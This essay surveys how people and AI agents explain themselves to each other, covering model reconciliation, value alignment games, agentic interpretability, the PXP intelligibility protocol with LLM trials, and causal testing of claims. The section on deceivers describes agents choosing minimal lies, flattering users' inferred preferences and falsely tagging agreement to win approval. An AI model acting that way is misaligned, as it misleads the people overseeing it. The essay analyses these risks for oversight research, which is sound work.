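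Suppose plan A costs 10 and plan B costs 12 in the agent's model. Plan A goes through a door that the person wrongly thinks is locked, so she thinks A costs 15 and B costs 12, and expects the agent to follow B. If the agent follows B without explaining, it makes no corrections and loses 2, for a total of 2α. If it follows A and tells her the door is open, it makes one correction and loses nothing, for a total of 1. Explaining is therefore better when α is above 0.5, and following B is better when α is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two are equally good. The condition rules out following A without explaining, because A costs more than B in her model.

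The threshold for α depends on how many corrections the explanation needs and how much the detour wastes. If B cost 30 in both models and the person thought A cost 35, the detour would waste 20, and mentioning the door would be better for any α above 0.05. If justifying A took five corrections, with B back at 12, α would have to exceed 2.5. A low α suits an agent that has difficulty communicating, such as a Mars rover with little bandwidth.

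The formula only penalizes corrections, which is a weakness if the aim is oversight. When the agent follows B without comment, the person goes on believing that the door is locked, and she has now watched the agent behave as if it were. The next plan that depends on the door will puzzle her just as much. If an agent always does what people expect, they may never discover that they are wrong about it.

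Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off on 27 people, who played the commander of a robot searching a damaged building. Each player had a map from before the damage and had to say whether the robot's route was the best one. Players earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. On average, the robot's optimal routes cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the player's map. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one correction. The robot could avoid explaining itself by taking routes that fitted the old map, but these cost 16, about three times as much as the optimal ones.

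Players asked for explanations less often when the route fitted their map, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the fact that people do not plan optimally. The second reason is a problem for the definition, because a plan can be optimal in a person's model and still puzzle her if she hasn't worked out what that model implies. She may then need help with the reasoning, which correcting her facts won't provide.

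The method also needs both models written out in full, and it can be slow when they differ in many ways. On six test problems, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds with two differences between the models, and between 53 seconds and about an hour and a half with ten. A planning robot draws its explanation from the same model it uses to compute its plan, so the explanation can hardly be unfaithful in the ways the previous section described. A language agent usually has no such list of actions and costs to explain from. The definitions still give its explanations a useful goal, which is to supply the missing fact that would make the agent's choice look sensible to the particular reader.

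### When the agent's model is wrong

The standard account assumes that the agent is right and the person needs correcting. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states this assumption, but adds that giving an explanation may also reveal an error in the robot's model. Suppose the agent mentions that the door is open, and the person replies that she locked it an hour ago. Plan A then has an actual cost of 15, which makes B the better plan, so the agent has avoided a loss of 3 by speaking up. If it had followed B without explaining anything, it would have chosen the better plan by luck and still believed that the door was open. The explanation was useful because it gave her a specific claim to criticise.

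*Human-AI Symbiosis*, a 2021 survey by Zahedi and Kambhampati, sorts research on human-AI teams by who helps whom and whose knowledge the researchers assume to be correct. All the work it lists in which AI helps people assumes that the AI system knows best. Among studies in which each side helps the other, it classes eleven as making the same assumption and only three as treating the two sides' knowledge as equal or not comparable.

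*On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the further assumption that the agent knows what the person believes. The robot offers an explanation, the person replies with her evaluation, and the robot uses it to work out what she believes before trying again. This makes explanation a conversation, although the paper still treats the person's model as an approximation of the robot's.

Bidirectional explicability is the condition in which person and agent can each make sense of the other's conduct and reasons. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a way for the two to reach something close to it without assuming that either begins with a complete picture. Both sides give explanations, and the aim is to minimise

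d(robot's plan as the person predicts it, robot's actual plan) + d(person's plan as the robot predicts it, person's actual plan)

where d measures how far apart two plans are. Reconciliation is complete when both distances fall below a small threshold.

In their example, a robot and a person are preparing a dinner party, each with a list of facts about the task. The exchange starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not predict. If the robot predicted that she would cook and she begins to set the table, it tells her what it predicted and observed, and asks her to explain the difference. A language model uses her answer to identify which side lacks information and which facts are missing. If the robot lacks them, another language model rewrites its planning model and the robot describes the change. If the person lacks them, the robot tells her. Finally, the robot asks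 her to restate what it said, which is a less strict check than having both sides tag their messages as agreement or refusal.

This proposal by Moorman and colleagues describes an experiment with people but reports no results. Both sides would start with facts that are correct but incomplete, so nobody would wrongly believe that a door is locked or have to decide which of two conflicting claims is true. The formula doesn't detect false beliefs that both sides share. If the person and the robot both wrongly believe that the door is locked, each will predict the other perfectly while both take the long way round. The formula also compares only plans, so it doesn't detect when two parties agree on a plan for incompatible reasons.

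### Learning what people want while explaining

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested two-way communication in a computer game with 135 people. A human commander and three robot scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown map. Along the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, or collect resources. The researchers gave each commander percentages for how much each of these four goals mattered, and the scouts had to infer them. In each round, every scout proposed a move, and the commander accepted or rejected it.

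The scouts learned from these answers by assuming that a commander is more likely to accept proposals that fit the percentages, and that a commander who knows the scouts are learning will choose the answers that teach them most. Because of the second assumption, they also considered which answers the commander could have given and didn't. One group of 45 people saw only the proposals. A second group also saw a brief reason for each, such as that the route was among the fastest. A third saw a full account of what the scouts would gain and give up, and of how their estimate of the commander's priorities was changing.

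The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the scouts' estimates with the true priorities. The correlation was 0.2 with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement must have come through the commanders' answers, which were more useful when the commanders knew why a scout proposed a move.

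Brief explanations did about as well as full ones by this measure, and the gap between 0.4 and 0.5 could be chance. Full explanations helped people more when Yuan and colleagues asked them what the scouts currently believed the priorities were. People who saw no explanations got no better at answering this during the game, however many moves they watched. Trust in the scouts did not differ detectably between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

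This is the clearest evidence here that explanations from one side can improve the corrections they get back, but the conditions were favourable. The commanders had exact priorities written for them, which people overseeing real work rarely have. The explanations were faithful by design because they filled fixed templates with the scouts' actual estimates. The researchers left for later work whether better agreement led to better results in the game.

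Accepting or rejecting a proposal conveys little. If a person rejects plan A, the agent doesn't know whether she objects to the route, the cost or the noise. An explanation such as "I locked that door" tells the agent which belief to change. *Talking Back* (2025) explores how people might explain their judgments to AI systems, so that the systems learn to make and explain judgments in terms closer to human ones. A trainer who has to give reasons might also notice a prejudice before the system learns it. The paper's argument is about design, and older techniques for drawing out experts' knowledge are a precedent for it.

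Even a good reason may be hard for the system to use. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), people correct the simplified model they see in an explanation, and someone then has to translate the correction into the complicated model behind it. Suppose an explanation shows that an image classifier tells dogs from fish partly by the background. The user can object in one sentence, but no single number in the network represents "background". In the planning account the translation is trivial, because each correction refers to one line of the model. A language agent can add the objection to its notes and read it next time, but, as the previous section showed, what it reads and writes need not determine what it does.

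### Teaching people a model's concepts

In the examples so far, the person and the agent shared a vocabulary of doors, arms and costs, but a large model may make distinctions for which people have no words. Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind want the model itself to act as a teacher. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic interpretability as a model taking the initiative in helping a person understand it over many turns of conversation. The model builds a representation of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses it to improve the person's understanding of the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the network's internal parts.

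Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including failed experiments and developers' discussions, identifies what the current developers have overlooked and suggests what to try next. They suggest testing whether such a conversation works by asking the person to make predictions. For example, a user might learn through conversation that a model rates flowery answers highly, and then try to predict how it will rate new answers. This resembles the tests of simulatability in the previous section, except that the explanation is a whole conversation.

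Kim and colleagues report no experiments. They say controlled comparisons would be difficult because the person's replies are part of the method, so no two people receive the same explanation. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. Hong and Roth's results give reason for caution, since explanations helped their automated judges far more than they helped people. Kim and colleagues also accept that models often can't explain accurately why they behave as they do, but hope that a person who proposes test cases and a model that answers them can work out the reasons together.

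The closest completed test, which involved no conversation, used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for patterns of activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and helped another AI system solve chess problems, then turned these into puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

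Four top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and became better at finding the moves it would choose. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that people can learn knowledge previously found only in the machine. Moves that had looked wrong to the players now made sense, though nobody had put the correction to their model of chess into words. The sample was very small and unusual, and chess has an agreed measure of success, so the result may not generalise. The study also did not test whether a system that models its pupil would teach better.

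Ayonrinde (2025) makes a related proposal in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on bidirectional human-AI alignment. A good explanation of a neural network must be faithful to the network, understandable to the person interpreting it, and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde thinks interpretability researchers concentrate on faithfulness and neglect the person. The proposed remedy is "concept enrichment", the use of the system's own representations to teach people new and useful concepts. Ayonrinde analyses two forms of it, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. The paper argues for a research direction, and the experiment by Schut and colleagues is so far better evidence for the idea than any from language models.

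Researchers differ on whether people or agents should adapt their vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues have the person supply the concepts, and train classifiers to recognise each one so that the agent can describe its model in the person's terms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues instead that existing human languages are inadequate for this, and that people need new words for what models have learned. For overseeing ordinary work, the person's own vocabulary seems the better starting point. An engineer who must learn a new concept before she can judge a fix has to rely on the agent to teach it honestly.

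### How a good model of the user helps a deceiver

An agent that knows what a person believes also knows which false statement would persuade her. Suppose she correctly believes that the door is open, so that plan A costs 10 and plan B costs 12, but the agent wants to follow B. If it tells her that the door is locked, A costs 15 in her model and B becomes optimal. This takes one "correction", the same number as in the honest case. Model reconciliation prevents such lies only by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's own model. Without that rule, the same search finds the smallest set of lies that makes a plan look sensible. Sreedharan and colleagues show how to generate lies with these tools, and discuss cases in which a lie might benefit the team.

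The person can't check the rule, because she sees the agent's statement about the door and not its model. Even without lying outright, the agent can fit its answers to preferences it has inferred without saying so, as the models that Gema and colleagues tested often did. A system built to track its user's beliefs would have more information about her, and whether it used that information to teach or manipulate her would depend on its aims.

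Kim and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say their approach needs a cooperative model, and that inspective methods may be better where the stakes are high. They argued in 2025 that most advanced models did not yet consistently show severe, overt deception, which gave people time to learn from them. For models that might deceive, they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would disable or amplify parts of the network while asking the model to explain what changed, and look for conflicts between its account and what they had done.

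Nobody has shown that this works. The same paper says that models understand little about their own behaviour, so a wrong account during the surgery might come from ignorance rather than deceit. Researchers would first need to know how often an honest model gets such questions wrong.

Developers could also change what they reward. In Yuan and colleagues' game, the scouts adjusted their explanations according to how satisfied the commanders said they were. This was harmless because the explanations followed fixed templates and their contents were accurate, but an agent free to write anything could raise its score by pleasing people. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests asking agents for claims that people can test, or rewarding agents according to how well people perform after reading their answers. An agent that lied about the door would then lose its reward if the person tried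 the handle, but not if she believed it and went the other way.

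## A protocol for exchanging predictions and explanations in both directions

In the dinner-party proposal by Moorman and colleagues, the robot checks that the person has understood it by asking her to repeat what it said. But people can repeat a sentence they don't understand. Her response to the explanation would be better evidence, since someone who changes her mind because of it, or finds a flaw in it, has probably followed it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) builds a protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages, around such responses. It is called PXP, for "predict and explain". Each side sends a prediction, an explanation and a tag that records how these compare with what it last received. Two-way intelligibility is then a formal property of the exchange that an observer can determine from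 the tags.

### Michie's classification and the six axioms

The idea goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, who argued in 1982 that people can follow a machine's reasoning only if it fits the limits of human memory and calculation. In 1988 he divided machine-learning systems into three classes. A weak system only has to use data to improve its performance. A strong system must also communicate what it has learned in a form that people can understand, which Michie assumed would be symbolic, such as a list of rules. An ultra-strong system must also teach people well enough to improve their own performance. A weak system may still be extremely accurate, because "weak" refers only to how little it has to communicate.

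Michie's classes concern what a machine communicates to a person. Experts also explain things to machines, and Baskar and colleagues suggest that machines may also be limited in what they can take in. They therefore state six axioms, three for each direction. A person's explanation is intelligible to the machine if the machine ratifies it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. The other three axioms swap the person and the machine. Each condition is sufficient, but an explanation may be intelligible even if none of them holds.

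Refutation is on the list because someone must understand an explanation to raise a relevant objection to it. In one example, a system trained to detect Covid-19 classed a chest X-ray as negative and listed its reasons, including a low probability of air-space opacification, a clouding of the lung. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation left out clouding in the upper right lobe that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist disagreed with the explanation but had evidently understood it.

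### How an agent chooses its tag

An agent in PXP has a hypothesis, which is its current model of the subject, and five functions:

- PREDICT returns the agent's answer for a given case.
- EXPLAIN returns its reason for that answer.
- LEARN updates the hypothesis in the light of a new message.
- MATCH decides whether two predictions are the same.
- AGREE decides whether two explanations agree.

The protocol lets whoever builds the agent define these functions. If predictions are numbers, MATCH might allow a small difference between them. If explanations are logical rules, AGREE can test whether two rules are equivalent. There is no standard test for whether explanations in ordinary language agree, and Baskar and colleagues think builders may need a model trained on data to decide.

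When a message arrives, the recipient works out its own prediction and explanation for the same case and compares them with the sender's.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Predictions do not match** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

If the two sides agree on one part and not the other, the recipient runs LEARN and produces a new prediction and explanation. It sends REVISE if both of these are now true, and REFUTE if not:

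MATCH(new prediction, sender's prediction)

AGREE(new explanation, sender's explanation)

REVISE therefore means that the recipient has changed its position and now fully agrees with the sender. An agent that changes its position but still partly disagrees sends REFUTE. Two more tags, INIT and TERM, open and close the session.

Suppose the question is whether the payments job will run tonight with a longer timeout. The author opens with INIT, predicts that it will, and explains that the old timeout was too short. The critic makes the same prediction, because the job might now wait until the other program releases the lock. But it thinks the lock caused last night's failure, and nothing in the author's message changes its view, so it rejects the author's explanation and sends REFUTE. The author then adopts the critic's explanation and sends REVISE. Their predictions and explanations now match,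 so the critic sends RATIFY.

The exchange goes differently if the question is what the engineers should change. The author says the timeout, because it was too short, and the critic says the lock, because it blocked the job. Their predictions and explanations both differ, so the critic has to send REJECT without first running LEARN, even though it understood the whole report. If the two agents share standards of comparison, only another REJECT or the end of the session can follow. Criticism would be most useful to an author that is wrong about both the fix and the reason, but the protocol ends the exchange early in that case.

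PXP also has no tag for a question. An agent may ask for a prediction or an explanation in its opening message by leaving that part blank, but it can't ask for clarification later. Baskar and colleagues compare PXP with a 2019 model of explanatory dialogue by Madumal and colleagues, in which an explainer may answer a question with another question. They trace the limitation to MATCH and AGREE, which return only true or false and so can't represent an agent that doesn't yet know whether it agrees. An engineer who wants to know which program held the lock would have to refute or reject the explanation instead of asking.

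### The definitions of intelligibility

The definitions apply only to compatible agents, whose MATCH and AGREE functions return the same results for the predictions and explanations they exchange. If the author treats "the timeout was too short" and "the lock lasted too long" as the same explanation and the critic doesn't, the two are incompatible, and their exchange might never end. Compatible agents can still refute each other indefinitely, so a version called PXP(k) allows at most k repetitions.

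Consider a session between agents m and n. It is one-way intelligible for m if and only if

- the tags that m sends to n include at least one RATIFY or REVISE, and
- the tags that m sends to n include no REJECT.

The session is two-way intelligible if and only if it is one-way intelligible for both m and n. "Intelligible for m" refers to what m can understand, so the evidence is in the tags that m sends.

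Baskar and colleagues define Michie's stronger classes, strong and ultra-strong intelligibility, over all interactions between a person and a system. The system is strongly intelligible for the person if every interaction is one-way intelligible for her, and ultra-strongly intelligible if she also sends REVISE in at least one interaction. A later paper, which puts the protocol into practice, applies the terms to single sessions. A session is strongly intelligible for an agent if every tag the agent sends, other than INIT, is RATIFY or REVISE, and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of these is REVISE.

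The payments exchange that ended in agreement is two-way intelligible. By the single-session definitions, it is also ultra-strongly intelligible for the author, which only revised, but not even strongly intelligible for the critic, because the critic began with a refutation.

One of Baskar and colleagues' examples doesn't fit their own rules. They imagine a machine that predicts correctly by luck and explains itself in gibberish. The person keeps refuting the explanation, and the machine keeps revising it. The paper classes this session as intelligible for the machine but not for the person. But a proof in the appendix implies that such a session can't happen between compatible agents, because a machine that sends REVISE already agrees with the person on both the prediction and the explanation. The example works only with a looser meaning of "revise", and the working version of the protocol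 adopted one.

### Older systems described in the new terms

Baskar and colleagues took published work on people and machine-learning systems and tagged what each side had done, rather than running the protocol themselves. This also provides some figures on accuracy.

In the Covid study, the radiologist assessed 30 test images and judged the system's prediction correct on 21, wrong on five and uncertain on four. Four of the 21 correct predictions came with an incomplete or incorrect explanation. In PXP terms, the radiologist ratified 17 messages, refuted 11 and rejected two. Under the definition, only the 17 ratified cases are intelligible for the radiologist. Under the axioms, the 11 refuted cases, including the X-ray with the overlooked clouding, are intelligible too, for a total of 28.

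Baskar and colleagues made the definition stricter on purpose. If someone refutes a mathematical proof and ends the session, the tag doesn't show whether she found a faulty step or couldn't follow the proof. The definition and the axioms don't contradict each other, because the axioms are meant to be incomplete and the paper proves only that sessions which satisfy the definition also satisfy an axiom. But the stricter rule is awkward for oversight. A critic that understands bad work and keeps refusing it gets the same result as one that can't understand it, so training critics to score well on this measure would train them to give in.

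The most successful example is PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory reports in chemical pathology. It showed a pathologist its conclusion and the sequence of rules behind it. A pathologist who disagreed entered a correction, and the system added or changed a rule to fit. PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days, and all the rules came from a pathologist with no programming experience. It interpreted around 500 reports a day and gave the right conclusion for the right reasons about 92% of the time. By 2013, a commercial descendant had about 3,000 rules and had interpreted reports on about seven million patients.

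Each correction in PEIRS produces the sequence INIT, REFUTE, REVISE, RATIFY, which is two-way intelligible. The design guarantees this because PEIRS had to accept whatever the pathologist entered, so the exchange would have been just as intelligible, in the formal sense, if the pathologist had been wrong every time. The reason to think well of PEIRS is its accuracy figure, which can't be determined from the tags.

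Dash and colleagues studied explanation from people to machines, the reverse of most research on explanation. They gave neural networks chemists' knowledge about molecules, such as known ring structures, and tested whether it improved the networks' predictions of the molecules' activity. Simple layered networks improved on 71 of 73 datasets, and networks designed for graphs improved on 63. Baskar and colleagues count each improvement as a REVISE from the machine. By that measure, the chemists' knowledge was usually intelligible to the networks, although chemists could not understand the networks.

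### Trials with language models

*Implementation and Application of an Intelligibility Protocol for Interaction with an LLM* (Srinivasan, Bania and colleagues, 2024) presents the first working version of the protocol. A program calls on the two sides in turn, for up to ten messages per session, and stores the messages in a shared database. The language model always sends the first message.

In the X-ray task, GPT-4o-mini looked at 20 images, four for each of five diseases. For each image, it said whether a particular disease was present and wrote a short report as its explanation. A database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human expert, and another model, GPT-4o, decided whether the two reports were consistent. In the drug task, Claude 3 Opus proposed a way to synthesise each of 20 approved drug molecules and explained its plan. One of the researchers, a chemist, read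 each proposal and chose a tag directly. The researchers ran the X-ray task five times and took medians, but ran the drug task only once because it needed the chemist's time.

| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Drug synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| One-way intelligible for the human side | 16 | 18 |
| One-way intelligible for the model | 16 | 20 |
| Two-way intelligible | 16 | 18 |
| Strongly intelligible for the human side | 13 | 11 |
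| Strongly intelligible for the model | 14 | 18 |
| Ultra-strongly intelligible for the human side | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strongly intelligible for the model | 0 | 7 |

The high two-way figures partly reflect the models' existing knowledge. In 11 of the 20 drug sessions, the chemist ratified the model's first proposal and the model ratified the chemist's reply. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a degenerate form of strong intelligibility, because neither side had anything to explain. The seven sessions in which the chemist objected and the model changed its proposal show that the model could act on a chemist's written criticism, but the chemist's approval is the only evidence that the new proposals were better. The experiments measured only intelligibility and left the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the explanations for later.

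The zeros for the human side have different causes. The X-ray task used a fixed database, which can't revise anything, so its zero was inevitable. The chemist was free to send REVISE and never did. Michie's highest class requires the machine to teach the person, which never happened in these trials. They were a weak test of such teaching, since an expert may have little to learn about molecules that are already approved drugs.

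The working version also departs from the formal protocol in ways that make sessions look more intelligible. An agent cannot send REJECT until the session has reached a minimum length, though this does let criticism continue when the two sides disagree about everything. And an agent sends REVISE whenever it has changed its own answer and some disagreement remains, even if the change brings it no closer to the other side. A model that replaced one bad synthesis with another would count as having understood the chemist. That may be why all 20 drug sessions were intelligible for the model, including the two that were not for the chemist.

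The model can reach agreement more easily in the X-ray task. In a sample prompt, the researchers tell the model that its diagnosis and explanation are both wrong, and give it the correct explanation. Since the diagnosis is a yes or a no, that leaves only one other answer. The correct explanation mentions that the patient had chest pain after a high-impact injury, which nobody could see in an X-ray, so a model that revised its report to agree with this would be copying.

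### Who decides whether two explanations agree

The tags depend on AGREE, and both sides in the X-ray task used a language model for it, which was asked roughly whether two reports were consistent. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a session in which the database refuted the model's explanation, the model refuted the database's and kept its own nearly unchanged, and the database then ratified the model's explanation. The database held the same report throughout, so only the language model used for AGREE can have changed its verdict.

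The researchers give two reasons why this can happen even at a model's least random setting. The model's second explanation only had to be judged consistent with its first, not identical to it, and by then the comparing model had more of the conversation in its context. Whichever was responsible, the final RATIFY made the session intelligible for the human side, though nobody on that side had understood anything new. The researchers don't report how often the comparing model agreed with a radiologist about whether two reports were consistent, so it is hard to know how many of the tags are right.

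This problem also undermines compatibility, which the definitions depend on. If the comparing model gives different answers at different points in a session, two agents may not share a standard. The researchers also had to assume that the chemist's tags followed some consistent standard, because the chemist had no written MATCH or AGREE function.

### Understanding and compliance

If an agent ratifies everything it receives, every session counts as strongly intelligible for that agent. If we treat each silent approval at the company He and colleagues studied as a RATIFY, all the code approved that way counts as strongly intelligible for its reviewers, including any code they didn't read.

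The formal protocol offers some protection against an agent whose MATCH and AGREE functions always return true. Such an agent becomes incompatible with a partner that makes real comparisons as soon as the partner finds a difference, and the definitions then don't apply. But an observer who sees only the tags can't tell that this has happened.

An agent that gives way can meet even the compatibility requirement. Suppose its MATCH and AGREE functions work properly, but LEARN adopts whatever the other side said last. Whenever the two sides agree on either the prediction or the explanation but not both, this agent sends REVISE and its partner ratifies. The session is then ultra-strongly intelligible, the highest grade, for the agent that gave way. The performance axiom should rule out such cases, since adopting a false explanation doesn't improve performance. But to connect their definition to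 the axioms, Baskar and colleagues assume that an agent has improved whenever its revised view agrees with the other side's, which is false when the agent gives way to a wrong objection.

An evaluator would need evidence from outside the exchange to tell whether an agent understands an explanation or is just complying. The evaluator could send some deliberately wrong explanations and count how often the agent ratifies them or revises its view to fit. It could also ask the agent to apply an explanation it has just ratified to a new case. If the author has understood the critic's point about the lock, it should expect the payments job to fail again on a night when the other program holds the lock for hours, even if the timeout is somewhat longer.

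### Explanation between machines

PXP treats both sides alike, so neither has to be a person. Omicini had argued in *Not just for humans* (2020) that AI systems should first of all explain themselves to each other. In his example, some agents in a legal system are neural networks trained on past cases, and others reason by logic from the text of the law. They would need to understand each other's proposals before they could give a well-argued joint proposal to the people who decide. Omicini wants every such agent to be "explanation-ready", with a component that expresses its conclusions and the process behind them in symbols that other agents can use.

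Omicini defines explanation as the explainer's act alone, in which the explainer changes one representation into another, as when a teacher turns an equation into a drawing of a curve. This act neither requires nor ensures that anyone understands. By this definition, an agent has explained itself as soon as it has produced the text. PXP also records how the recipient responded.

The accuracy of that record depends on the agents' honesty. Omicini warns that designers of open systems, which agents from many sources can join, can't assume that every agent says only what it believes. In PXP, each agent compares the messages privately and reports its own tag. An author that wanted approval could send REVISE with the critic's explanation attached and keep working from its old one. To detect this, an overseer would have to compare the author's later actions with the explanation it claimed to have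 accepted.

Most agents don't exchange even this much. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 protocols for communication between agents, including the widely used Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. They found that most handle the delivery and format of messages well but give agents little help in asking for clarification or checking that both sides mean the same thing. With ordinary error codes, an agent often can't tell whether another agent refused a request or lost its connection. PXP at least makes disagreement explicit. Yuan and colleagues take its REFUTE tag as a sign that an agent has understood the other's reasoning and found it wrong. That reading follows the axioms, but Baskar and colleagues don't think a tag can show that much.

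Two agents can also understand each other perfectly and agree on something false. PXP therefore includes an oracle, a participant whose predictions are always right and which represents a measurement or an experiment. If either agent has the oracle's prediction for a case, the session ends in full agreement, and matching between predictions is transitive, then both agents' predictions match the oracle's. The oracle doesn't provide explanations, however. Running the payments job tonight would show whether it succeeds with a longer timeout, but both agents could still be wrong about why it failed.

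## Causal claims about a piece of work and how to test them

To find out why the payments job failed, the engineer has to change the suspected causes one at a time. She can do this because both agents made causal claims. The critic's claim, "Without the lock, the job would have finished", predicts what would happen if someone removed the lock, so she can remove it and run the job again. If the job still fails, the critic was wrong, however well it wrote. If the critic had instead called the diagnosis careless or the code hard to follow, she would have had to decide how much its opinion was worth.

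This makes causal claims perhaps the most useful thing a critic can offer someone who can't judge the work herself. She doesn't have to trust the critic or know much about databases, as long as she can remove the lock and count the failures. An agent's claims about its own reasons are harder to test, because she can usually change only what the agent reads. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of models' behaviour in this way, by editing the prompts.

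### Correlation, mechanism and experiment

A cause, in the sense that matters here, is something that makes a difference when someone changes it. The lock causes failures if removing it, and leaving everything else alone, makes failures rarer. In the usual notation, "do" marks a condition that somebody sets rather than merely observes:

effect of the lock = P(failure | do(lock present)) − P(failure | do(lock absent))

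The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this mathematics, sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) illustrates them with coffee and exams. We can ask whether students who drink more coffee get higher marks (seeing), whether marks would improve if we made students drink coffee (doing), and whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85%, would have done worse without it (imagining). The answers can differ. If hard-working students drink more coffee, coffee drinkers will tend to get higher marks even if coffee has no effect on marks.

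The critic could support its claim about the lock with a correlation, for example that the job mostly fails on nights when another program holds the lock. But if both programs process more data at the end of the month, the extra data could cause both the long locks and the failures. The critic could also describe a mechanism, in which the job waits for the lock until it runs out of time and fails. That explanation may be true, but the author can give an equally coherent one about the timeout. Or the critic could report an experiment in which someone removed the lock and the failures stopped.

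When people argue that one thing caused another, they mostly describe how the cause led to the effect. *Causal Argument* (Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, 2017) reports Oestermeier and Hesse's analysis of ordinary texts, in which 78.2% of causal arguments did this and the next most common type made up 3.9%. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well argue the same way.

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that people often give an explanation when asked for evidence. For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), she asked people what causes problems such as failure at school or a return to crime after prison, and then how they would show that they were right. Many only said more about how the cause might work, which Kuhn called pseudoevidence. The word "because" may make it easier to confuse explanation with evidence. Hahn and colleagues note that it introduces both causes ("it failed because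 of the lock") and grounds for belief ("we know it was the lock, because the log shows it").

Brem and Rips replied in 2000 that people may know the difference between explanation and evidence, and fall back on explanations because they have no data. Participants offered evidence more often when asked to suppose that they could get any information they wanted. Lack of data is a fair defence for someone answering questions about crime in an interview, but a poor one for an agent that could rerun the job. If such an agent answers a request for evidence with a more detailed story, the engineer should treat its claim as untested.

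### Critical questions

Before running an experiment, the engineer can look for weak points in the argument. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, called argumentation schemes, and matched each with critical questions about the points where it tends to fail. In the scheme for arguing from cause to effect, the speaker claims that one kind of event generally causes another and that the first will occur in this case, so the second will too. The payments agent argues this way when it says that jobs with longer timeouts generally finish, so this one will too.

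Walton's questions for this scheme are, in substance:

- How strong is the causal generalisation?
- Is the evidence for it good enough?
- Could other factors stop the effect from occurring in this case?

The critic's objection answers the last of these questions, since the lock may stop the job from finishing however long it waits. An older list by Hastings, which Hahn and colleagues reproduce, also includes the question of whether the cause is sufficient to produce the effect.

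Walton and his co-authors have a separate list of questions for arguments from correlation to cause: whether there is a correlation, whether there is reason to think it more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor could be causing both. Two failures on two locked nights might be a coincidence, and the end of the month is a possible third factor.

According to Godden and Walton (2007), a good argument of one of these kinds creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and a critical question removes that presumption. This rule makes criticism easy, because anyone can ask whether a third factor might explain any correlation without having read the work. A question that names the factor is much more useful, because the author can check it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) makes questions specific in a similar way for moral dilemmas. A judging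 model identifies the argumentation scheme in another model's reasoning and rewrites the scheme's general questions to refer to the people and actions in the case.

Language models can produce useful questions, though not reliably. In a 2025 competition, systems had to write three critical questions about each argument in a set drawn from spoken debates, including those of the 2016 US election. In *CriticalBrew at CQs-Gen 2025*, El Baff, Opitz and Diallo had several copies of a model propose questions, discuss or reconsider them, and pick the best. In their top entry, 78% of the questions counted as useful on the 186 arguments used during development, but only 55% did on the 34 arguments in the final test. Using more copies improved the questions, but adding rounds of discussion made no difference.

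Good answers to critical questions don't establish that a claim is true. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that Walton never developed the schemes systematically to lead to true beliefs, and that many of them are fallacious by that standard. Hahn and colleagues similarly argue that the strength of an argument from correlation depends on its content, and that statistical methods can assess that strength in ways that three critical questions cannot. *TRACE* (2026) uses the questions more modestly, by pairing them with tests. Asking whether a third factor is involved leads to a search for confounders, which influence both the supposed cause and the effect. Asking whether the relation would survive an intervention leads to an estimate of the causal effect.

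Some of these tests take almost no effort. For example, if the database's records show that the other program took the lock after the payments job failed, the lock didn't cause the failure.

### The payments dispute as an experiment

Suppose the records show that the lock came first. The engineer copies the database to a test machine and runs the job 80 times, 20 times under each combination of the two suspected causes. She uses the same data every time and puts the runs in random order, so that nothing else differs systematically between the combinations. The numbers of failures, invented for this example, are:

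| Failures in 20 runs | Short timeout | Long timeout |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock present** | 18 (90%) | 17 (85%) |
| **Lock absent** | 1 (5%) | 0 (0%) |

She compares the rows to find the effect of the lock. Removing the lock cuts the failure rate by 90 − 5 = 85 percentage points with the short timeout and by 85 − 0 = 85 points with the long timeout. The average reduction is 85 points.

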